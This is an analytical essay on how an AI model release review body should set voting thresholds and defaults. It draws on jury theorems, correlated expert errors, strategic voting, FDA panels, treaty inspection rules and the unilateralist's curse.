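Nitzan and Paroush's main theorem also allows members to differ in skill. Each vote should carry a weight of ln(c/(1 − c)), where c is the member's probability of being right. A member who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. If the rule favors neither outcome in advance, the stronger member should therefore prevail even against five of the weaker ones. Equal votes are best only when members are about equally skilled. Few bodies could adopt unequal weights without a dispute, and a new body would have no record from which to calculate them.

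### Inputs that nobody has measured for AI

Calculating any of these cutoffs requires knowing what share of submitted models are dangerous, how often reviewers approve dangerous models and safe ones, and the relative harm of approving a dangerous model and halting a safe one. Nobody has measured any of these values for frontier AI releases, and modest changes in them change the cutoffs a lot.

With the same five members, if 5% of models are dangerous, requiring four votes instead of three is worthwhile when approving a dangerous model is at least 51 times as bad as halting a safe one. That threshold rises to about 267 if 1% of models are dangerous and falls to about 2.7 if half are. A body that put the ratio at 99 would choose a simple majority at 1%, four votes at 5% and unanimity at 50%. Small changes in members' skill also matter. If 5% of models are dangerous and members approved 30%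 of them instead of 20%, the threshold would fall from 51 to 20.

The ratio of the loss from a false approval to the loss from a false halt depends on whether a refusal is permanent. If a developer can return in a month with the same model, a false halt only delays the release by a month, whereas a permanent refusal loses everything the model would have been worth. If the delay causes a tenth of that loss, a ratio of 20 for a permanent refusal becomes 200 for a delay, and the best rule moves from a majority to four of five. This supports a strict threshold for first approval only if developers can resubmit quickly, and quick resubmission brings back the problem of repeated tries unless the developer has to change something first.

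A release body would also struggle to learn its own error rates, because it cannot tell which of its halts were false. The voting model also sorts releases into safe and dangerous, although the same AI model can be acceptable behind a developer's safeguards and dangerous with open weights. It also assumes that members vote on their own judgement under any threshold, which game theorists dispute. The cutoffs are therefore mainly useful for checking arguments. Someone who calls for unanimity ought to be able to defend a cost ratio in the thousands, a much higher share of dangerous models, or reviewers much worse than those in the example.

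### When members err together

The small numbers at the bottom of the first table come from multiplying five chances of error, which is valid only if the errors are independent. Members of a review body mostly read the same test results, often from the developer, and many will have trained in the same field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that secret ballots stop members from influencing each other's votes, but that shared evidence can still mislead all of them at once. If a dangerous behaviour never appeared in testing, every additional member who reads the test report is likely to approve. According to the entry, adding members can at best make a group as reliable as the evidence it shares.

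A simple way to model correlated errors is to suppose that all five members vote as a bloc 30% of the time, with the accuracy of a single member, and vote independently the rest of the time. When they vote as a bloc, the threshold makes no difference, and the body approves a dangerous model 20% of the time. This contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 percentage points to the false approval rate under every rule.

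| Votes needed to approve | False approvals, independent | False approvals, 30% as one | False halts, independent | False halts, 30% as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 10.1% | 2.7% | 6.4% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 6.5% | 16.5% | 16.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 6.0% | 55.6% | 43.4% |

Unanimity lets through almost 200 times as many dangerous models as it would if votes were independent, and it still blocks 43% of safe ones. Raising the requirement from four votes to five lowers false approvals by less than half a percentage point and raises false halts by 27 points.

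Unanimity is then never the best threshold. At cost ratios between 51 and about 247, four of five has the lowest expected loss. Above 247, refusing every AI model does better than any threshold, although with independent members unanimity would have been worth using up to 26,000. After a 5 to 0 vote to approve, the chance of danger is 0.6%, compared with 0.004% under independence, because all five members may be voting on one shared opinion. In this calculation, a 4 to 1 vote leaves a lower chance of danger, 0.09%, because the dissent shows that the members were thinking separately.

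That last result and the 6% floor both depend on the crude assumption that members either agree completely or judge separately, and nobody should write a rule that prefers split votes. If instead some dangerous models are harder to spot than others, a member's chance of approving one varies from model to model. When that chance follows a beta distribution with an average of 20%, and the correlation between any two members' votes is still 0.30, false approvals come to 7.1% under four of five and 2.3% under unanimity. Requiring the fifth vote now reduces false approvals more than it did under the earlier assumption, but 2.3% is still about 70 times the rate for members who vote independently.

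### Measured correlation among experts

The best measurements of how often experts err together come from studies in which they estimate quantities whose true values the researchers know or later learn. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, used a set of such studies from Delft University of Technology. They marked each estimate as above or below the true value and checked how often experts missed in the same direction. Among eight experts on how pollutants disperse, the average correlation was about 0.55, and individual pairs ranged from 0.23 to 0.76. Among five investment managers forecasting office rents, it was 0.32. A statistical test rejected independence in about half the panels. These tended to be panels that had answered many test questions, so some of the others may have had too little data to reveal a correlation.

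Larger panels gave a similar answer. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) analysed 40 panels with 698 experts in all and found an average correlation of 0.39 between experts in where the true value fell within their stated ranges of uncertainty. Experts were much less alike in whether their 90% ranges contained the truth at all, so the correlation depends on which kind of error one counts. *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017) covered the whole Delft database and found that, in the studies with correlation between experts, forecasts improved when the method of combining them accounted for it.

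These studies concern numerical estimates rather than votes to release a model, so their figures apply only loosely here. They still suggest that 30% is an ordinary value rather than a pessimistic one. If members voted as one 39% of the time, the minimum false approval rate in the example would be 7.8%, and at 55% it would be 11%. No AI release body has a long enough voting record to calculate its own figures.

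Correlation also limits what a body gains from more members. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n estimates are equally precise and each pair has the same correlation r. Their average is then as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates. At r = 0.39, ten experts are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more experts can never raise that number above 2.6. An article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, likewise suggests that ten similar experts may give the same information as two or three independent sources.

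Voting procedure can add to the correlation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts to vote on new drugs, and it switched from sequential to simultaneous voting. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) used the switch to estimate that about half of members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that members did so in 9% of sequential votes. These panels resemble a release body more than the estimation studies do, since their members judge a product's safety and vote yes or no. Simultaneous voting is no harder to run, so a release body has little reason to have members vote in turn.

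### Extra votes or extra evidence

A stricter threshold for approval is easy to adopt because it takes only one line in a charter. It suits a body whose members judge separately and whose false approvals would do far more harm than its false halts. Even then, the body can often get a better result by adding members or improving their evidence.

In the independent example, the four-of-five rule gives 0.7% false approvals and 16.5% false halts. Adding two more independent members and requiring five of seven votes lowers these rates to 0.5% and 7.4%. Keeping five members but improving the tests, so that each approves 90% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones, gives 0.9% false approvals and 0.9% false halts under a simple majority. Compared with the four-of-five rule, that is slightly more false approvals but about 95% fewer false halts.

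When members often vote as one, adding any number of colleagues who read the same report does not lower the 6% floor. Reducing the share of cases in which they vote as one from 30% to 10% cuts false approvals under a four-of-five rule from 6.5% to 2.6%, while false halts barely change. Giving members separate sources might achieve this, for example by having some of them rely on tests that the developer neither designed nor ran. Adding an outside auditor who only reanalyzes the developer's own results would bring in little new information.

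*Why Are Experts Correlated?*, a paper on advice, models judges who each draw on a set of cues, or pieces of information. How far the judges agreed depended heavily on how correlated the cues were, which supports looking for separate sources. But adding judges typically improved accuracy faster than adding cues, so a body with a fixed budget may do better to hire another competent reviewer than to commission another test that resembles the ones it has.

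Discussion spreads each member's information to the others, which makes them better informed but also makes their judgments more alike. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (2024), a study of FDA advisory panels based on meeting transcripts, found that deliberation significantly increased the accuracy of their decisions, so keeping members apart to protect their independence would probably be a mistake. A release body could have members record private votes before they meet and cast binding votes simultaneously afterwards. The private votes would show how often members reached the same view separately, and comparing the two rounds would show how many changed their minds.

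## Do stricter voting rules still work when members think about each other's votes?

Stricter rules still reduce false approvals, but by less than calculations based on independent votes predict, and the gap is largest under a unanimity rule. Those calculations assume that each member votes on her own assessment whatever the threshold, but game theorists have argued since the 1990s that a careful member would not. If a release needs every vote, she can reason that her vote matters only when all her colleagues approve, take their approval as evidence that the model is safe, and set her own doubts aside. Discussion before the vote reduces this problem, both in theory and in laboratory experiments, but it also gives members new ways to influence one another.

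### Why a doubter might vote yes

A vote is pivotal if changing it would change the result. The same five members as before independently approve 85% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, and 5% of models are dangerous. The cost ratio is 99, so approval makes sense only when the chance of danger is below 1%.

One member finds the test results worrying. Based on her own reading alone, the chance that the model is dangerous has risen from 5% to 22%, and she would refuse it. But if release requires unanimous approval, her vote changes the outcome only when the other four members approve. Four approvals from reviewers this good are strong evidence that the model is safe, and combined with her own bad reading they put the chance of danger at 0.09%. She would want the model released in that case, so she votes to approve.

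The argument defeats itself if everybody follows it. When doubters always approve, an approval carries no information, and she should go back to 22% and refuse. The stable point lies in between. It is a Nash equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no member can do better by changing only her own vote. Let σ be the chance that a member with doubts approves anyway. She is indifferent between her two votes when

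p/(1 − p) × (0.8/0.15) × [(0.2 + 0.8σ)/(0.85 + 0.15σ)]^4 = H/A

With p, A and H as defined earlier, σ is 0.23. Members of a real body would not choose their votes at random, but the result is much the same if those with mild doubts approve and those with serious doubts refuse.

| Votes needed to approve | False approvals, members vote their own assessment | False approvals, members reason strategically | False halts, own assessment | False halts, strategic |
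|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 4.7% | 2.7% | 6.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 0.8% | 55.6% | 45.8% |

Unanimity is about 26 times as likely to let a dangerous model through when members vote strategically than when they don't. It then does slightly worse than a four-of-five rule on false approvals and far worse on false halts. Under a simple majority, strategic voting instead makes members more reluctant to approve. A member who is satisfied with the model sometimes votes against it, because her vote decides the outcome only when her colleagues have split two to two, and that split should worry her.

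The row for four of five does not change because, at a cost ratio of 99, four of five is already the best threshold for adding up the evidence. Austen-Smith and Banks showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996) that, even when all members want the same thing, it is rational for everybody to vote on their own assessment only if the threshold is the best one for adding up the evidence.

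Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, applied the idea to criminal juries, where convicting an innocent defendant corresponds to approving a dangerous model. They found that unanimity can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, that many other rules, including simple majority, do better, and that the chance of convicting an innocent person may rise with the size of the jury. In the release example, false approvals under unanimity also rise, from 0.8% to 1.3%, when the body grows to twelve members, because each added member makes a doubter more confident that someone else would have spotted a real danger. If all twelve voted on their own assessments, they would approve only about one dangerous model in 240 million.

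Two features of a release body weaken the effect. First, a member who thinks a false approval is more than about 1,160 times as bad as a false halt would refuse even after four approvals, so unanimity works as intended in a body of such people. Second, if her colleagues have all read the same report and tend to miss the same things, their approvals should reassure her less. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the average Cooke found among experts, four approvals count as roughly 1.8 independent ones by Clemen and Winkler's formula. That raises the chance of danger from 0.09% to around 2%, and she should vote against. The conversion is rough because the formula is for numerical estimates, not votes. But when shared errors make a unanimous vote poor evidence of safety, they also give a doubter good reason to refuse.

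### What happens when a refusal is not final

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, a jury acquits whenever it fails to convict. But according to *Nonunanimous Acquittals* (Povilonis, 2026), real juries in 49 states must be unanimous either to convict or to acquit in serious criminal cases, and any other vote results in a hung jury and a mistrial. In Oregon, ten of twelve jurors can acquit. A single juror who doubts the defendant's guilt can therefore cause a mistrial but not an acquittal, and prosecutors can try the case again.

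*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) added the possibility of a retrial to the model. A juror who can force a retrial no longer has to choose between convicting on thin evidence and letting a probably guilty person go, so she has less reason to suppress her doubts. Coughlan found general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium, and showed that in those equilibria unanimity leads to fewer trial errors than any other rule.

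The same logic can apply to a release body if a failed vote leads to more testing and a second hearing. Suppose a refusal then does a twentieth as much harm as a permanent ban. The ratio of the harm from a wrong approval to the harm from a wrong refusal rises from 99 to 1,980, and the cut-off for voting against falls to about 0.05%. The doubter's estimate of 0.09% is now above the cut-off, so she votes against. Unanimity is harder to defend when a refusal is permanent, because a doubter will hesitate to be the one who blocks the product.

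### Talking before voting

Coughlan's other change was to let jurors hold a straw poll before the formal vote. If they all report honestly, the poll reveals all their evidence, they agree on what it implies, and the formal vote only confirms that agreement. But they report honestly only if their preferences are similar enough.

Suppose the five reviewers will approve a release after three favourable reports. That threshold suits four of them, but the fifth would want four. If her own reading is favourable, her report changes the decision only when exactly two colleagues also report favourably. Three favourable readings are too few for her, so she claims to have doubts. The others may come to expect this and discount her reports.

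*Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006) shows that when members can hold any form of discussion, with any number of rounds and with public or private messages, every voting rule short of unanimity allows the same set of outcomes. In the proof, members settle the decision in discussion and then all vote for it. Under a simple majority or a four-of-five rule, one defector cannot change a result that everybody else supports, so nobody gains by defecting, and the threshold does not affect what members are willing to reveal. Under unanimity, a single defector can change the result, so that rule allows only a smaller set of outcomes, all of which the other rules also allow.

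The theorem establishes what a group could do but doesn't predict what it will do. It also allows members to vote for an option they dislike because their own vote would not change the outcome. *Deliberation and Voting Rules* argues that the whole equivalence depends on this assumption. Gerardi and Yariv answer that under mild restrictions the result holds without such votes, provided that no member is a blind partisan who wants one outcome whatever the evidence. Jury selection tries to remove such partisans, but appointments to a review body may not, particularly if developers or political parties choose some of the members.

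Other models of discussion also count against unanimity. Gerardi and Yariv summarise two by Austen-Smith and Feddersen. In one, three members each send a single public message before voting, and they share more information and make fewer errors under majority rule than under unanimity. In the other, if members will reveal everything under unanimity, they will also do so under any other rule. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought."

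### Two laboratory tests

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory with two jars of coloured balls. One jar held seven red balls and three blue, and the other held three red and seven blue. The experimenters picked a jar at random, each participant privately saw one ball drawn from it, and groups of three or six voted on which jar it was. In the unanimity groups, the verdict was red only if everyone voted red. A participant who saw a blue ball was in the same position as the juror with doubts.

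People with a blue ball still voted red 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six, where the theory predicted 31% and 65%. So people at least behave as if they reason about being pivotal, but they adjust to group size less than the theory requires. The theory's most alarming prediction is that the chance of a wrong red verdict rises from 14% with three people to 19% with six. If everybody with a red ball votes red, the observed voting rates imply that it falls from about 17% to 7%. The experiment therefore supports the warning that unanimity protects less than it seems to, but not the claim that larger unanimous groups are more dangerous.

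Some groups also held a straw poll first. Participants mostly revealed the ball they had drawn, though less fully than Coughlan's theory predicted.

*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) used larger groups, of nine, and compared simple majority, two-thirds and unanimity. It also varied whether members wanted the same outcome and whether they could chat freely before voting. The theoretical predictions for members with the same aims assume that each sees one ball, which points to the right jar 70% of the time. Without talking, a strategic group should choose the right jar about 90% of the time under simple majority and 66% under unanimity. If members pool what they know, they can reach 90% under either rule.

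The results followed that pattern. Without discussion, the rules gave significantly different outcomes in the directions that theory predicted. With discussion, the differences shrank a great deal, and groups did better under every rule, including groups whose members had conflicting interests. In their messages to the whole group, participants consistently revealed what they had seen.

This is the best evidence that a small body whose members talk freely should worry less about the exact voting threshold. But discussion was easy in this setting, because whether a ball is red or blue takes one word to report and means the same to everybody. A reviewer's unease about how a model behaved in a long test takes an hour to explain, and a colleague may read the same transcript differently. In laboratory experiments where messages cost the sender something, the differences between voting rules reappear,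 and communication stays high only under unanimity. Reviewers with a 30-day deadline are closer to that case than to free discussion.

### Who does the reading?

Members also decide how hard to study a case. Careful study takes one member's time but benefits everybody, so members tend to study less than would be best for the body as a whole. *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (Persico, 2004) models a committee whose identical members pay for information and then vote. A good rule has to encourage study as well as combine the votes well. Persico found that requiring a large majority to change the status quo can be the best rule only if each member's information is accurate enough, regardless of members' preferences or the cost of information.

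Under a strict voting rule, one member's work may count for little when the model is dangerous. A member of the five-person body then decides the outcome 15% of the time if approval requires a simple majority, 2.6% of the time if it requires four votes, and 0.16% of the time if it requires all five. Somebody else will almost certainly refuse under a strict rule, so a member who mainly wants to stop dangerous models has little reason to examine the evidence closely. When the model is safe, however, one member's mistaken refusal decides the outcome about half the time under unanimity. A unanimous body might therefore work harder to clear up its own false alarms than to find dangers.

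In Persico's model, members only vote on what they privately learned. A release body can also make one member responsible for cyber tests and another for biological ones, and publish who examined what. The named reviewer of the cyber results then cannot count on a colleague to catch what she missed. An appointing authority that wants a strict threshold probably needs to fund this division of labour too, because otherwise members may vote after only skimming the evidence.

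Another way to adjust is to change the size of the body. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2020) modelled wrongful convictions, wrongful acquittals and hung juries together in *Accuracy of Verdicts under Different Jury Sizes and Voting Rules*, and concluded that small unanimous juries and large non-unanimous ones are alternative ways to reach accurate verdicts. Neither option covers large unanimous bodies, such as a treaty council of many governments acting by consensus.

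### Voting in turn

If members vote one after another, they can copy each other even without reasoning strategically about whether their own vote will be decisive. Suppose the first three members of the five-person body vote on their own assessments and all approve. A fourth member who has doubts can calculate that, even with her doubts included, the chance of danger is now below 0.4%. That is under the 1% cut-off, so she approves, and the fifth member does the same. The vote is 5 to 0, but it reflects only three members' assessments. After such a vote, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 0.07%, compared with 0.004% after five independent approvals.

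Until 2007, members of the FDA's advisory committees announced their votes aloud in turn. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) describes that year's reform. Amid suspicion that some experts colluded with drug companies, the agency kept the votes public but made members vote at the same moment, so that nobody could wait to hear the others. After the change, the share of questions that ended in a unanimous vote fell from around 45% to 26%.

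A drop like that could also reflect harder questions or different members, so Newham and Midjord built a model of individual votes to separate copying from honest agreement. They estimate that 9% of sequential votes went against the member's own view. That may seem low given how much unanimity fell, but a few copied votes are enough to turn a split result into a unanimous one. The finding should apply to a release body that also works mainly from the developer's data and votes in public.

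Simultaneous voting does not stop members from influencing one another during the discussion. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory* examined FDA meetings on heart devices from 1997 to 2005 in which at least one member dissented. Members whose seats made them speak later were significantly more likely to be in the minority. This held for sequential votes and, more weakly, for simultaneous ones. A plausible explanation is that early speakers framed the question and won over enough members to form the majority. A body can easily reduce the effect by drawing the speaking order at random.

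Herding can make a split vote more reassuring than a unanimous one, as bloc voting did in the earlier calculation. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Informative jury disagreement* (2025) quotes an article that makes the same case about convictions. *When Consensus Acquits*, a theoretical paper, makes a related argument about courts that an interested party may have captured, by bribing the judges or otherwise winning them over. A captured court is hardest to tell from an honest one when both vote unanimously. The paper gives the example of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if the vote to convict was unanimous. A release body should not copy that rule, because one member could then be tempted to dissent for show, but a long run of unanimous approvals is a good reason to audit how its members reach their views.

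### How often juries hang

Juries that must be unanimous agree far more often than independent voting would allow. If twelve jurors each had an 85% chance of reaching the right verdict and voted without talking, they would all be right only 14% of the time. Kalven and Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966), whose data *The Hung Jury* reviews, used questionnaires that judges filled in for 3,576 criminal trials in the 1950s. About 5.6% of juries hung where the law required unanimity, and 3.1% where it accepted a majority verdict. The states with each rule also differed in other ways, so the 2.5-point gap is only a rough measure of how much the unanimity rule raises the rate of hung juries.

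Most of the agreement comes from discussion. Kalven and Zeisel concluded that a lone holdout generally gives way, and that a jury usually hangs only when a sizeable minority disagrees on the first ballot. The figures don't show how many of the jurors who gave way were persuaded and how many were worn down.

Experiments with mock juries suggest that stricter voting rules lengthen discussion. In *Inside the Jury* (1983), Hastie, Penrod and Pennington showed 69 juries a filmed murder trial and required twelve, ten or eight votes out of twelve for a verdict. Juries that needed all twelve votes deliberated for well over two hours on average, compared with about an hour and a quarter for those that needed eight. Juries with looser rules also tended to vote early and stop once they had enough votes, which left the minority less time to speak. But in a 2000 experiment summarised by Gerardi and Yariv,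 Blinder and Morgan found no significant difference in decision time between majority rule and unanimity when groups solved an urn puzzle and a monetary policy problem.

A release body should expect to fail less often under a strict rule than the 56% in the table of independent votes, but more often than the 6% for juries. A judge can make deadlocked jurors keep deliberating, and they will never judge the same defendant again, whereas members of a review body go home at night, take calls from people with an interest in the result, and know that the same developer will return with another model.

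### Four judges out of seven

Two American state supreme courts need a supermajority to strike down a law. Nebraska's constitution requires five of seven judges, and North Dakota's requires four of five. Both courts are small bodies of experts who confer before voting. Laws have sometimes survived under these rules even though most of the judges thought them unconstitutional.

In *Thompson v. Heineman* (2015), four of Nebraska's seven judges concluded that a law on the route of the Keystone XL oil pipeline violated the state constitution, one vote short of the five needed to strike it down. The other three held that the landowners had no right to bring the case and declined to consider the law itself. This had the same effect as voting to uphold the law, but they didn't have to defend it. North Dakota requires four of its five justices to strike down a law. Three found the state's school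 funding system unconstitutional in 1994, and it survived. In November 2025, three found the state's abortion ban unconstitutional, and it took effect again.

These cases show a limit of Gerardi and Yariv's theorem. It implies that judges who confer could reach the same results under either rule, yet a simple majority would have reversed all three outcomes. The theorem probably doesn't fit such cases because the judges have the same briefs and disagree about what the law requires, so they have no private evidence to share. The laboratory results should hold for a release body when its members disagree about facts, such as whether a safeguard would stop a determined attacker. When they agree on the facts but differ over how much risk is acceptable, the threshold will decide the outcome, as it did in Nebraska.

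### Experts with names and reputations

Nearly all the theory assumes that members care about the outcome and not about how they voted, an assumption Gerardi and Yariv state explicitly. This is reasonable for anonymous jurors but not for named officials. A reviewer who approved a model that later helped somebody attack a hospital will have to explain her vote, whether or not it decided the outcome. Fear of having to do so would keep a member from approving a model despite her doubts, so the rise in false approvals under unanimity may well be smaller than the table suggests. But false halts would increase, since members would also reject models that they privately think are fine.

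Pressure can also push members towards approval. Under unanimity, everyone knows who blocked the release, and a developer or minister has only one person to win over or replace. If approval takes four of five votes, a refusal needs at least two members, who can support each other. A single dissenter can't stop the release, so if the body publishes each vote with its reasons, she can put her doubts on record at little personal risk. Under unanimity, voting on those doubts would make her solely responsible for the refusal, and that is when she is most tempted to defer to a more confident colleague.

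## Should stopping a release take fewer votes than approving one?

A short stop should take fewer votes than an approval, but a lasting one usually should not. Letting one member of a review body freeze a release for a few days allows the body to react quickly and correct that member's mistakes afterwards. But if one member could block a release permanently, the five-member body in the earlier examples would keep more than half of all safe models off the market. The default outcome applies whenever too few members vote in time, and changing it can affect a body's errors more than requiring an extra vote.

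### Two treaties with opposite defaults

If every member votes yes or no, it makes no difference whether a rule counts approvals or refusals. "Four of five must approve" means the same as "any two can refuse". The two rules differ when members are absent, abstain or run out of time, because a missing vote in effect counts against release under the first rule and for release under the second.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state that suspects another of cheating demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice. Under Article IX, states should first try to settle their doubts by exchanging information, but this does not limit their right to ask for an inspection. The inspection goes ahead unless the convention's 41-member Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. Stopping it takes three quarters of all council members, or 31 votes, and the council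 may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the opposite default. An on-site inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council vote for it within 96 hours. If 40% of each council voted for an inspection and everyone else voted against it, the chemical weapons inspection would go ahead, because the opponents would fall short of three quarters, but the nuclear inspection would not. If nobody abstains, the two rules give opposite results whenever support is between 27% and 59%.

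Each default guards against a different mistake. A suspected state will usually have friends on the council, and the chemical weapons rule prevents a modest number of them from protecting it. The test ban rule guards more against states using inspections as a pretext for spying. The treaty text published by CTBTO (2023), which runs the monitoring network, requires verification to be no more intrusive than the job needs, and requires states not to abuse it. According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), the five recognised nuclear powers made deals with one another on verification during the 1996 talks. China wanted inspections to be harder to start, and the threshold of 30 came out of a bargain between it and the United States.

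The test ban treaty also changes its default partway through an inspection. Inspectors must send the council a progress report within 25 days. The inspection then continues unless a majority of all members (26 votes) decides within 72 hours to end it. Drilling for evidence requires a separate majority vote in favour. A release body could likewise let staff keep using a model unless members vote to stop it, but require a new vote before anyone publishes the weights.

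There is little evidence of how either treaty rule works in practice, because no state asked for a challenge inspection in the chemical convention's first 25 years and the test ban treaty has never entered into force. Calculating vote outcomes gives a better idea of how much the default matters. The table assumes the same five members as before, each of whom independently approves 85% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. Approving a model takes three votes if the default is to block it, and halting a model takes three votes if the default is to release it.

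| Who votes | False approvals, silence blocks | False approvals, silence releases | False halts, silence blocks | False halts, silence releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five members | 5.8% | 5.8% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Four members, one seat vacant | 2.7% | 18.1% | 11.0% | 1.2% |
| Five members, each missing the vote 20% of the time | 3.2% | 25.1% | 19.1% | 1.4% |

The default has no effect when everyone is present. With one vacancy, it changes the rate of false approvals by about 15 percentage points, whereas raising the threshold from three votes to four in a full body changes it by only 5. The default may therefore matter more than the threshold when drafting the rules.

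### The energy commission's tie

A US regulator has already been in the position of the four-member body. In 2021 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees wholesale electricity markets, had only four of its five seats filled. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, asked the commission to narrow a rule that made some subsidised power plants bid above a minimum price in PJM's market for future capacity. Under the Federal Power Act, such a change takes effect after 60 days unless the commission acts against it. The commissioners split two to two, so the change took effect in September "by operation of law".

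The tie helped PJM because of the kind of request it had made. A tie among the same four commissioners would have blocked a new interstate gas pipeline, because the builder needs a certificate from the commission before starting work. Two weeks later the commissioners tied again, over a new electricity market in the south-east, and that market also went ahead.

Such ties used to be almost impossible to challenge. In 2014 the commission deadlocked over the results of a power auction in New England, and higher prices took effect. Consumer advocates sued, but in 2016 a federal appeals court in Washington held that it had nothing to review, because a deadlock was not an order. Congress changed the law in 2018 so that when a filing takes effect because the commissioners are evenly divided or lack a quorum, their inaction counts as an order that people can challenge in court. Each commissioner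 must also put a written explanation on the record.

The four commissioners therefore published their reasons in 2021, and opponents of the PJM rule sued. In December 2023 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, reviewed the tie under the same deferential standard it applies to ordinary decisions and let the rule stand.

The energy case concerned prices, which a later order can correct, so it is a weak guide to how much harm a tied vote on an AI model could cause. But its remedy suits AI releases well. If a tie allows a release, the statute can require members to publish their reasons and let outsiders sue. If a tie blocks a release, the developer needs the same rights, because the body could otherwise refuse a release by never holding a vote.

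### Review deadlines for AI models

In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal AI rules that would make release the default. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office, would have to evaluate the most capable models before they came out. It could recommend safeguards but not block a launch. If it missed a statutory deadline, for instance because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could "deploy without penalty".

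In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that this requirement would have the least effect when the office is most overloaded. She would either fund the office to match its workload or replace the automatic permission with a time-limited extension. A House draft of the time implied funding of about $100 million a year, but Khan expects the bigger constraints to be classified computing facilities and experts whom industry can pay more. She grants that OpenAI's design has a legitimate aim, to keep a single government censor from being able to block a company's release.

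Suppose a body with a real power to refuse misses its deadline for one model in ten. Under a simple majority, false approvals rise from 5.8% to 15.2% if those models are released by default, and false halts rise from 2.7% to 12.4% if they are held by default. If an extension let the body finish four out of five late reviews before the default applied, false approvals would fall to 7.7%, but the developers of those models would wait longer.

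Under OpenAI's blueprint, a missed deadline does less harm than these figures suggest, because the testing office could not have refused the release anyway. A developer determined to ship despite a bad report would ship with or without one. But other developers would have fixed the problems the report identified, and the public would have learned the findings, which the blueprint requires developers to disclose. Senator Warner's July bill, which provides 21 days of access before release, has a similar default.

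Developers can also cause the delay. A company could submit three models in one week, or send its documents late, and wait for the deadline to pass. Drafters can prevent some of this by starting the clock only when the file is complete. But then someone has to decide whether it is complete, and a reluctant body could keep asking for one more document. A second deadline for that decision would help.

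Anthropic proposed a stricter scheme eight days after OpenAI. Khan describes it as modelled on aviation safety testing, with the government able to block or reverse the deployment of models that fail. Such a body would still need a rule for reviews that run late. If no model may ship until it passes, a hiring freeze at the testing office could halt every new model without a vote.

### The unilateralist's curse

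Some designs let any single member stop a release. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg explained what is wrong with such arrangements in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They considered a group of well-meaning people who can each take a step that affects everybody, such as scientists who could each publish a dangerous finding. The people share the same goal, but each judges the step's value with some error. If each acts on their own judgement, the step happens whenever the most optimistic person overestimates its value enough. The group therefore takes the step more often than it should, and the problem grows with the number of people.

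When any one member can halt a release, the most pessimistic member decides. If each member independently objects to 15% of safe models, a body with one member halts 15% of them, two members halt 28%, three halt 39%, five halt 56% and ten halt 80%, even though no member has become more cautious. The members don't have to sit on the same body, so the two departments that could stop models under the FRONTIER Act and the Homeland Security bill would count as two members.

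Among rival developers, the unilateralist's curse leads to too many releases instead of too many halts, because one optimistic company is enough to put a dangerous model on the market. A country could therefore have a review body that halts releases too often and developers that release models too readily, at least if some developers are outside the body's authority.

One remedy is for members to object only when they are very sure. To reduce the body's false halts from 56% to 2.7%, each member would have to object wrongly to only about 1 safe model in 185, instead of 15 in 100. Members this reluctant to object would together miss 24% of dangerous models, if their impressions of safe and dangerous models follow two overlapping bell curves that fit the figures above. A simple majority has the same rate of false halts but misses only 5.8%, because it uses the mild doubts of several people,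 which members would otherwise keep to themselves.

The 56% figure is based on members erring independently, and it drops to 43% if they vote as a bloc 30% of the time. It would fall further if members hesitated to be the only objector, but that hesitation would also weaken the protection.

### A short halt that lapses

The usual remedy is to let one member stop a release at once, but end the halt after a few days unless a majority confirms it. In the five-member example, 56% of safe models are halted, but a majority confirms the halt for only 2.7% of all safe models. The other 53% are delayed by a few days. If the delay is a week and a model earns its value evenly over two years, each delayed model loses about 1% of its value, so the delays reduce the value of safe models by about half a percent on average. Under a permanent veto, 56% of safe models would lose all their value.

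Nearly every dangerous model would also face a halt, since the chance that all five members miss the danger is 0.03%. But a majority must then confirm the halt, so 5.8% of dangerous models are still released, the same as under an ordinary majority vote. The short halt reduces lasting errors only if members learn something during it. If they use the week for tests that raise their accuracy to 90% on both safe and dangerous models, false approvals and false halts both fall to the 0.9% calculated earlier.

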